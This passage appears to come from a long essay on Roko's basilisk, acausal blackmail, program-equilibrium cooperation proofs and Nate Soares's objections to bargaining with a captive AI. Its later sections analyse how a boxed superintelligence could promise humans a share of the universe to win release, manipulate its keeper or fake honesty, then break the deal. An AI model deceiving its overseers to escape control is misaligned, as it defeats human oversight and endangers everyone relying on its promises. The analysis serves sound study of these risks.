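4. Those donors will give more if they expect punishment. If the AI arrives after their deaths and can punish only simulated copies of them, they must also care what happens to the copies.
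5. The AI's values allow it to torture a few people if enough others benefit.

Roko concluded that the AI might already be committed to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The future could then be delightful for people who had ignored the problem and hellish for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

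He proposed two remedies. A donor could buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate any winnings. Some version of the donor would win in some branch and donate the money, which Roko thought would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. He also wanted researchers to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would not let the AI use negative incentives on people trying to reduce existential risk. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

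Yudkowsky rejected the premise about the AI's values. He argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would not be friendly, and that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. This answers Roko's own example, provided that the builders give the AI the values they intended. It doesn't apply to an unfriendly AI that has other reasons to bring about its own existence, which is the kind later defenders of the argument have mostly had in mind.

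### Reception

Most LessWrong readers who responded rejected the argument. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for about five years. He later called the deletion a huge mistake. He explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but he had feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in hearing about it. The ban also hid the readers' rebuttals, and outsiders concluded that LessWrong and friendly-AI researchers had accepted the argument. Some took it for an appeal for donations. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 142 of 1,606 respondents said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk. Another 189 said they had, but only because they worried about everything.

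David Auerbach's 2014 article in *Slate* did much to spread the story. He argued that the basilisk endangers only people who are committed to timeless decision theory, because an AI would have reason to blackmail them if it saw that blackmail worked. This assumes that an agent following the theory would give in, which is the point in dispute. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), treated the thought experiment as implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form outside any church.

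Critics still make the religious comparison. In West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blogger describes the basilisk as a vengeful God who casts people into hell. The likeness may explain why the idea frightens people, but it doesn't show that the argument is unsound. The blogger makes a better point by asking why anyone should be terrified that a character based on them might suffer in a computer simulation. The commenter who said "Bring on the torture!" made the same point against Nelson. It works if the AI can punish only copies, but not if the AI arrives while the donors are still alive.

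The blogger also quotes Carl Brown, of Internet of Bugs, who thinks the story is harmful even when it comes with a warning not to take it seriously, because it leaves people with the impression of an impossibly powerful AI. Brown takes his version from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the AI offers to spare those who work to create it as fast as possible. That version does not convey that Roko was arguing against building the AI.

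### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier uses resources and cannot change what they did. In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, but he didn't consider it decisive. Causal decision theorists make this objection, and they also hold that one should defect against one's own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who rejects their reasoning there needs another reason to think the AI would not carry out the threat.

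Yudkowsky pointed to what the AI would gain by bluffing. It would like people to believe in the punishment but would rather not carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would most like to defect against someone who expects cooperation. Let *q* be the probability Alice assigns to Bob's carrying out the punishment. She gives if 10*q* is greater than 3, so Bob wants *q* to be above 0.3. If Alice can read his code, he can achieve this only by really being a punisher. If she can't, *q* reflects her general opinions about AIs, and Bob's actual policy doesn't affect it. He would then lose 1 by punishing her and gain nothing, even by the standards of a logical decision theory. An Alice who follows this reasoning should put *q* close to zero.

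In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong user who writes as Horosphere defends the basilisk against a different objection from critics, who had argued that the simulations would use too much computing power. Horosphere replies that the AI could carry out the punishment in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes in which it exists, and so keep most of its resources. A severe enough punishment would still frighten Alice. But if her fear doesn't depend on what the AI really does, punishing her isn't worth even a small amount of resources.

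It is also unclear why the AI would choose threats over rewards. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the AI must set aside some resources for the bargain either way, and that people would much prefer to help an AI that rewards its creators. Another thought a mixture would work best. An AI that believed Nelson's argument would also have a reason not to torture people, because it could not rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to see whether it would.

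A similar threat can arise without acausal reasoning. If people expected a rival group to build an AI designed to punish everyone who had not helped, they would have an ordinary reason to help that group or build their own AI first. The commenter who described this possibility saw no strong reason to think anyone would build such a machine.

### What a person would have to know

Alice can respond to Bob's policy because she has his code. Nobody in 2010 had the code of a superintelligent AI, or knew what it would look like. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge" to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He thought two AIs might manage to trust each other in a prisoner's dilemma if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate, but he saw no reason for a human to make a comparable effort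 to give a blackmailer a motive.

Fox, the main author of the standard article on acausal trade, similarly conceded in a comment that the theory holds in the limiting case of perfect knowledge and infinite computing power. In real life, he wrote, it depends on many assumptions about how well the two sides can model each other and how much each can do for the other.

The AI would need knowledge of people too. RationalWiki points out that an accurate copy of someone long dead would require information that no longer exists. This matters less for the donors Roko was writing about, many of whom could still be alive and had left a lot of writing online. The greater difficulty is that a donor's decision may not depend on what the AI would do. A donor who reads about the basilisk, panics and gives away her savings is reacting to a forum post. She would have done the same if the AI that eventually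 came to exist had no interest in punishing anyone, so the AI cannot count her donation as a result of its policy.

Horosphere thinks the fear itself supports the argument. Many people remain disturbed by the basilisk although they don't want it to exist and have heard the counterarguments, and some of them are likely to act on their fear. An AI that punished people would therefore exist in more possible worlds than one that didn't. But this argument includes everyone who is afraid, whether or not their fear reflects anything about the AI. Horosphere also concedes that an equally large group may have decided not to comply.

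The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Horosphere expects those who say the AI won't torture anyone to show it, because the possible harm is so great. Horosphere reports having asked for a very powerful counterargument for months without really receiving one. RationalWiki's editors instead list the assumptions that the argument needs, among them that a human can meaningfully model a superintelligence, that this particular AI will exist, that it has no better use for its resources, and that a tortured copy is still the same person. If nine such assumptions each had an even chance of being true given the others, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 512. Roko later mentioned a probability of about 1 in 500. Such a small probability would not be reassuring on its own, since most people would do a great deal to avoid a 1 in 500 chance of being tortured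 for a very long time.

### Rival AIs with opposite demands

Pascal argued that one should live as a Christian even if God is unlikely to exist, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward infinite. A common reply is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. In the original discussion of the basilisk, Yudkowsky similarly argued that one could just as reasonably postulate an AI that demands the opposite of what Roko's does. In 2020 Roko agreed that his argument fails for the same reason as Pascal's.

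The objection that an opposing AI cancels the basilisk's threat requires a reason to think the two AIs are nearly equally probable, and being able to imagine both is not such a reason. Suppose that a donor would lose 100 units by giving away everything and 1,000,000 by being tortured, and that the basilisk has a probability of 1 in 500. The expected loss from refusing is 2,000, so she should give. Now add a second AI that inflicts the same torture on people who do give. She should keep her money only if this AI is at least 95% as probable as the basilisk. If it is 90% as probable, giving still reduces her expected loss from torture by 200 units, which is more than the 100 she gives up.

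*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies, roughly, that Pascal's God could be anything, whereas the basilisk would come from the same planet as the people it threatens, within a few decades of their thinking about it, and their actions could help cause it. This distinction is fair and gives some reason to take an AI that favours its helpers more seriously than an arbitrary god.

However, it doesn't settle what the helpers should do. Roko's friendly AI wants people to give everything they have to friendly-AI research. An unfriendly AI that wants to exist has reason to want that research to fail, and Horosphere writes of being unwilling to contribute to alignment because of the basilisk. So the same person would have to do opposite things under the two best-known versions of the argument. Different unfriendly AIs would also disagree, since each would want people to help its own designers.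 A LessWrong user called Interstice argued that so many possible AIs would compete for influence that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any one of them. Horosphere answers that AIs able to threaten people acausally should also be able to settle their differences that way. Perhaps they could, but a frightened donor would then have to predict the outcome of a negotiation among all of them, which is harder than predicting a single AI.

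### Accepting trades and ignoring threats

Even a person who could predict the AI well might refuse to give in. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote of an "obvious equilibrium" in which you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He admitted that nobody had proved this, and said that until someone did, it should be obvious that people ought not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. This is a separate defence from refusing, and it is useful only to someone who might give in, since an agent that reliably refuses can think about blackmailers freely. Yudkowsky wanted to leave the worthwhile trades to a friendly AI, which could probably also act to cancel the blackmailers' motive.

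By 2014 Yudkowsky was presenting the rule as a result of decision theories he had helped to develop. He wrote that, under these theories, rational agents ignore blackmail threats, and threats about threats as well. The best support for this is the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017. A blackmailer has a program that will release information damaging to herself and the agent, at a cost of $1 million to each. Once the program is running, it will stop only if the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to receive the money.

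An agent who finds that the program is running, and who follows causal decision theory, will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. Functional decision theory instead recommends the act *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)],

where *V* is the value of the outcome, *P* the agent's beliefs, *x* its observations and *G* a graph of which things depend on which. The agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs *a*, then works out what follows for everything that depends on that output, including the blackmailer's prediction. If the output is "pay", she starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she never starts it and the agent loses nothing. So the agent refuses.

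This derivation is valid, but it proves something narrower than the rule because it assumes a blackmailer who never threatens anyone who would refuse. Suppose she mistakenly starts the program against a refuser with probability *e*. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better only if *e* is below one in a thousand. At an error rate of 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average, so the same theory recommends paying. It also recommends paying a blackmailer who starts the program regardless of what she expects the agent to do, since the agent's decision doesn't affect her behavior.

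The derivation also takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which things in the world depend on an algorithm's output. The mechanical blackmail problem specifies these dependences, but the two sides disagree about whether any exist between Roko's AI and the donors.

Some capable agents also might not change themselves to refuse blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes "retro blackmail", in which the blackmailer predicts the agent's response from its original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before she decides whether to blackmail it. Causal decision theory doesn't recommend committing to refuse, even though this looks like an obvious improvement, because her prediction is based on code she already has. For the same reason, it doesn't recommend switching to another decision procedure that would make the commitment.

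Soares later stated more explicitly that what a logical agent does depends on the range of situations it expects to face. It might exploit an opponent that cooperates unconditionally if it knew that the universe contained nobody else. It might act differently if that opponent had been more likely to be someone who responds to how unconditional cooperators are treated. The same holds for threats. Refusing is a good policy if most of the agents who might make threats first check whether their victims would give in, but a bad one if most would strike regardless. The rule therefore rests on a guess about which agents exist, since nobody knows how common each kind is.

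### Commitment races

The table for Alice and Bob has two stable outcomes. If Bob is certain to punish refusal, Alice should give, and she loses 3 while Bob gains 5. If Alice is certain to refuse, Bob should not punish, and both get 0. Each would therefore like to commit first. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called the general difficulty the commitment races problem. Agents that care about consequences have a reason to bind themselves early, before they have thought carefully about what others will do. If two of them make incompatible commitments, the result can be disastrous for both. In the table, if Alice commits to refusing and Bob commits to punishing refusal, Alice gets −10 and Bob gets −1.

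One LessWrong commenter tried to rescue the basilisk this way. Before looking at what anyone had decided, the AI could commit itself to punishing even those who refuse. It would lose a little when people held out, but gain when the commitment made them give in. People could respond by committing first, but the commenter doubted that most humans are capable of it. Another reader objected that precommitment is redundant between acausal traders, since each side already has whatever bargaining position follows from its nature. It is hard to say what committing "first" means when neither side can observe the other. But the two sides' bargaining positions may still be incompatible, whether they come from commitments or from each side's nature.

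Yudkowsky answers that commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He considers two people dividing $10, where $5 each would be fair, but one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree to the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person making the demand then expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have brought, and so gains nothing by committing early. If that person makes the demand anyway, Yudkowsky expects only about $3.33, but refusing every time would leave him with nothing.

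The same method gives Alice a milder rule than never giving in. If she gives in with probability *p*, Bob gains 5*p* − (1 − *p*) on average by threatening her, which is negative as long as *p* is below 1/6. She can therefore give in almost one time in six without making the threat worthwhile for him. If he turns out to be committed regardless, her expected loss is about 8.8 rather than 10.

This works only if Alice knows what the threat costs Bob and what her gift is worth to him, and both know what division is fair. Half is an obvious fair share of $10, but no figure is as obvious for what a donor owes an AI that does not exist yet. Alice would say she owes nothing. An AI that counts 150,000 deaths for each day of delay might regard her whole income as the fair amount and her refusal as the hostile act. LessWrong's article recommends a credible commitment never to give in, but concedes that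 nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

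## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Much of the dispute about the basilisk concerns what a donor and an unbuilt AI could know about each other. Logicians and game theorists have studied a case in which neither side has to guess. Two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code, chooses once and stops. This case is the best reply to the charge that acausal cooperation is too vague to assess, because all the assumptions are stated and anyone can check the proof.

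The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the subject its present form in 2004. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the other's (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). Suppose, as before, that each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 0.

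The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other gets 10 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, and both cooperate in a game played only once.

But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself to which someone has added a comment. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently invented the program in the 1980s, Howard in BASIC and McAfee as a formula of mathematical logic, and their versions would have defected against each other. Programmers could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but they would then have to anticipate one another's work, which is hardly possible for agents who have never been in contact.

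### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for identical text with a test of behaviour. Its program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs, because a program's text can be coded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

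Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. This result is less obvious. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and that both searches must fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case. After five minutes' discussion, about 95% predicted defection.

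Write ⊢ φ for "the system proves φ", and □φ for the statement, made within the system, that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. A sound system therefore can't prove this conditional for every statement, which is surprising because it sounds like something the system should accept even when S is false. For example, a system that proved "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1.

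For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has five steps.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B. These follow from the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two statements in step 1.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each.
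4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to step 4.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses essentially the same argument for a FairBot playing against itself.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the programs escape the apparent regress. It uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, "If Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove that the programs cooperate. The programs act on such a proof, so they do cooperate. This argument shows that if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so the argument proves Ψ, and the programs cooperate.

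The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues considered a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, provided they can search through long enough proofs, even though each looks more generous than FairBot. Here the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also conjectured that a program of FairBot's kind would defect against the more generous one and get cooperation in return, but they could not prove it. It can be hard to work out what two programs will do even when both are written out in full.

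FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 10 where it could have had 15. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues regard this as a mistake in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They compare it to someone with a cold infecting his friends to repay the virus for not making him sicker. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. If an unfriendly AI reasoned like PrudentBot, people who would be kind to it whatever it did could expect nothing in return.

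### Reasoners with limited resources

FairBot may have to search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, removed this requirement (the paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 under another title). His FairBot*ₖ* looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs. Write □*ₙ* for "there is a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Then there is some threshold *K* such that

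if ⊢ for all *k*, □*f*(*k*) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then ⊢ for all *k* > *K*, *p*(*k*).

The permitted length *f*(*k*) must grow faster than the logarithm of *k*, assuming that the system can encode and check its own proofs efficiently. If *p*(*k*) is the statement that FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with itself, it follows that *p*(*k*) is true whenever *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small, FairBot*ₖ* finds no proof and defects.

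The two programs needn't be alike. Critch's result covers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will, as long as their search limits are high enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code. An opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit gets no cooperation, even if it would have cooperated.

Searching through every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open the problem of building such programs with practical proof-search methods and running them on an ordinary computer.

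Critch also considered what the result implies for causal decision theory. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot would then have proved something false. This holds even if two FairBots run on separate computers and print their choices at the same moment, so that neither printout affects the other. A causal decision theorist might say that the second program would do better to print "defect", but it is logically impossible for it to do so while the first cooperates.

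However, the two programs have had some contact, because someone gave each one the other's code before they chose. A causal decision theorist deciding which program to *submit* could also favour FairBot, because the opponent will read what she submits. The programs' final choices are causally independent, but their knowledge of each other came from a causal exchange of code. Agents in separate universes would have to get that knowledge in some other way.

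### Payor's Lemma

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a shorter route to cooperation, which relies on a lemma by James Payor:

if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma shows that if verifying the group's trustworthiness is enough to make its members cooperate, then they do cooperate. The proof uses two rules: if the system can prove a statement, it can prove that the statement is provable, and if it can prove both an implication and its premise, it can prove the conclusion.

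1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, then any statement of the form "if …, then *x*" is true.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group can verify that it will cooperate, it can verify that it is trustworthy.
3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3, and means that the group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*). Line 4 has a proof, so the system can prove that it is provable.
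6. ⊢ *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Critch writes in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* that proving cooperation through Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines, including the proof of the theorem itself. The post also applies the lemma to three agents with different proof systems. Each agent checks that the group is trustworthy by the standards of all three.

The lemma may also suit uncertain agents better. Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very fragile. By that theorem, a system can prove that its belief in a statement would be reliable only if it already believes the statement. Probabilities don't work this way, since a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at only 5% can still be confident that her estimate is accurate. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski conjectured that some version of Payor's Lemma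 holds for many theories of probability that allow self-reference. But in 2025 he had no general decision procedure based on it, and GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

Demski also worries that small differences between proof systems could prevent agents from cooperating. Barasz and colleagues are more optimistic about FairBot, which can cooperate with another FairBot even if their axioms contradict each other, as long as both systems share a core strong enough for the argument. Demski is mainly concerned with more general agents, which search for the action with the best provable consequences. PrudentBot is also sensitive to the choice of system, because its second proof requires stronger axioms than its first. If it used the same axioms for both, it could not cooperate with itself.

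### Simulating the other program

A program could also predict its opponent by running it. But if each program runs the other, every simulation contains another simulation, and the process never ends. A proof can avoid this problem because it can refer to itself, as the sentence Ψ does, without working through every level. Critch and colleagues therefore argue that two agents can predict each other more efficiently with proofs than with simulations.

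Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 version of FairBot avoids endless simulation by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent once and does what the opponent did. If ε is 0.1, two such programs run nine nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright and ends the chain. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 15 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 2.4, so it would do better to cooperate and get 10.

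This method has a practical advantage if the agents are large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do, but one can still run it.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. At ε = 0.1, the process has only a one in nine chance of ever stopping. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how deep its simulations will go, then passes on a shortened version so that the programs it simulates must stop sooner. Because they share the sequence, they all stop together.

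Without shared randomness, programs that only simulate one another can't sustain every kind of cooperation. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but the first can get 14 by defecting while the other two cooperate. Hiring a lawyer stops him only if both of the others do so. If their simulations use independent random numbers, one may detect the defection when the other doesn't. Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs can't keep all three pirates cooperating, whereas programs with shared randomness can. AIs in separate universes would have no common source of random numbers. They could each calculate the digits of pi, but a simulated program might identify where in pi its sequence began and work out that it was being simulated.

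### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved that program games have many equilibria. Under his theorem, known as a folk theorem, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if the players could achieve it by choosing independently and each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma here, a player can always secure 1 by defecting.

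Suppose the first program always cooperates and the second cooperates 20% of the time. The first player expects 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the second expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14. This too is an equilibrium if each program defects whenever the other's code differs from the code specified for it. The terms are bad for the first player, but he would get only 1 by changing his program. The reverse arrangement, in which the first player gets 14 and the second gets 2, is also an equilibrium. If each player submits the program from the equilibrium that gives him 14, both get 1.

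Readable code therefore doesn't solve the bargaining problem from the basilisk debate. The game between Alice and Bob has two stable outcomes, one in which Alice gives in and one in which she refuses, and both satisfy Tennenholtz's conditions. Alice and Bob can read each other's code perfectly in both cases, so reading code can't determine whether the threat works.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, the players face a coordination or bargaining problem that programs like FairBot don't resolve. FairBot needs no theory of bargaining in the prisoner's dilemma because one of the two actions is already labelled "cooperate". In a trade between AIs, both would have to work out what counts as cooperating, such as how many paperclips one should make in exchange for the other sparing a planet.

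The best program to submit depends on which opponents one expects to meet, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues thought such opponents unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of an optimal program that took this into account.

### Where the assumptions hold

The theorems about FairBot assume that each program has the complete code of the specific opponent it faces, and that this code will actually run. They also require the two proof systems to have enough in common, and both sides to agree on the payoffs and on which action counts as cooperating. LaVictoire and colleagues noted that even artificial agents would rarely be able to read each other's code, and treated mutual code-reading as a limiting case. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results show that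 sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet."

Very little of this applies to people and a superintelligence. People don't have source code to hand over, and they don't reason from a fixed set of axioms. An AI might predict them well anyway, but they could not predict it well. Nate Soares makes this last point as one of his objections to bargaining with a captive AI.

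One-sided prediction can be enough for some bargains. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. Any money sent doubles to $6, and the second player then either keeps it all or returns $4. The second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first submits one that simulates the second player's program twice and sends the money only if it is fair both times. This is an equilibrium, although only one program examines the other. (A single simulation would not be enough. The second player could then keep everything a quarter of the time and raise her average from $2 to $2.25, whereas with two simulations it would fall to about $1.69.)

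But the player who has to trust the other must be able to predict what the other will do. An AI that could predict people accurately might spare them because it foresaw that they would reward it later. People who had to act first would have no comparable way to check what the AI would do.

Two superintelligences that never meet could come closer to satisfying the assumptions. Both could handle long proofs, and each might have chosen a design that is easy to reason about. Critch's theorem would not require them to have similar code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. (Critch has since extended this reasoning from pairs of agents to norms that many civilizations might share.) But neither would receive the other's code. Each could imagine a FairBot in another universe and prove how it would behave, but could not prove that it exists there or that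 it has the right idea of who its partner is.

A strict FairBot would therefore defect here, because it cooperates only when it has a proof about its actual opponent. An AI willing to act on probabilities might do better. Suppose its unseen partner would certainly answer defection with defection. The AI should then cooperate if the chance that the partner answers cooperation with cooperation is above 0.1. To estimate that chance, it would need to know how many AIs in other universes follow such a rule, and how accurately they can guess the design of an AI they have never observed.

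## Bargaining with a captive AI: Nate Soares's objections

Suppose people have built a paperclip maximizer and keep it on an isolated computer. It can't make any paperclips unless they release it, but once released it can turn everything within reach of Earth into paperclips. They offer to release it if it will later use half of the universe for whatever people value. The AI has reason to accept, since half a universe of paperclips is far better than none. If it follows a logical decision theory, perhaps it will also keep its word, just as such an agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city.

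Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, rejected this hope in his essay "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" (18 October 2022). He had often heard people suggest that a paperclip maximizer would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. He thought they had mistaken logical decision theorists for agents that are friendly to one another.

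### Cooperating with a rock

Soares holds that a logical decision theorist cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. He illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A character called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, regardless of what the agent will do, and lets the agent take either or both. The agent takes both because, unlike in the original problem, the million doesn't depend on its choice.

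For the same reason, the agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock does the same thing either way, so with the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets 15 by defecting and 10 by cooperating.

Soares allows for an exception. Suppose 10% of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that exploits rocks then averages 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4, while one that cooperates with everybody gets 10. In general, an agent that exploits rocks gains 5 from each rock and loses 9 from each opponent that refuses to cooperate as a result. It should therefore cooperate with rocks if there are more than five-ninths as many of these opponents as rocks.

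How common a kind of agent is has to be measured by its wealth, which this AI counts in paperclips. Soares thinks humanity is probably a rich "rock", because it would give an AI half a universe whether or not the AI deserved it. He doubts that enough aliens would object on principle, or that all of them together could offer the AI as much as it would gain by betraying us. One reader replied that aliens might have many universes' worth of goods to offer, depending on how far their goals conflict with the AI's. Soares acknowledges that his view of what most wealthy agents are like is a guess.

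### Would the keeper have released a traitor?

Soares expects that a real superintelligence would not bargain, because it could manipulate whoever held the key. Even if it couldn't, he expects some bureaucracy would let it out because a competitor was close behind. He sets both problems aside and imagines a single keeper whom nobody can manipulate.

The keeper studies the AI, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe on average. The next laboratory's AI would probably give people nothing, so the keeper lets this one out. Once the AI has spread across the universe, it considers whether the keeper would still have released an AI that was going to break the deal. The keeper would have, because any AI that looked the same would have got the same 50%. The AI therefore keeps everything, and gets twice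 as many paperclips as it would have by honouring the deal.

Let *a* be the chance that the keeper releases the AI if it is going to keep its word, and *b* the chance if it is going to betray them. If it has promised a share *f* of the universe, keeping its word yields *a*(1 − *f*) on average and betrayal yields *b*. A logical decision theorist keeps its word only if

*a*(1 − *f*) > *b*.

For half the universe, *a* has to be more than twice *b*. A keeper who releases the AI on a guess has *a* equal to *b*, so the condition fails however small the promised share is. A guess of 99% would do no better than one of 50%, because it would still be the same guess for an honest AI and a traitor. (An AI that followed causal decision theory would break the deal in any case, since the keeper has already turned the key.)

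*Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument without decision theory. People can't tell which AIs will keep their promises, so they treat them all alike, and an AI with inhuman goals has no incentive to keep its promise.

This requirement led to a dispute about the history of the idea. Wei Dai recalled early discussions in which he took Yudkowsky to imply that a human and a logical decision theorist could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If so, Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares was attacking. Yudkowsky answered that he would have said logical decision theorists coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". Another reader argued that building an AI isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because people can't make their choice conditional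 on what the AI will do. Dai pointed out that prisoners in the standard dilemma can't do that either. Yudkowsky himself had introduced the idea that players could do it by simulating or reasoning about each other.

The keeper's problem is harder if the AI is a vast collection of numbers that nobody can interpret. An honest AI would want the keeper to understand it, since otherwise it might never get out. But a dishonest AI has more to gain by seeming honest, because it gets the whole universe rather than half. If a dishonest AI could give the same assurance just as convincingly, that assurance leaves *a* and *b* equal. The keeper needs to know how the AI will decide in the distant future, when it may have rebuilt itself into something far more capable, and that no hidden part of it will later override the commitment.

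People often trade with partners whose intentions they can't read, usually by keeping something back. Thompson (2025) applies this to a misaligned superintelligence in an economic model where what the AI receives depends on how it has behaved so far. If people can withhold what they would produce later, even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity has a reason to trade on credit rather than steal. The keeper of a captive AI, by contrast, has only one thing to sell and has to hand it over before the AI pays.

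### Price, competitors and wording

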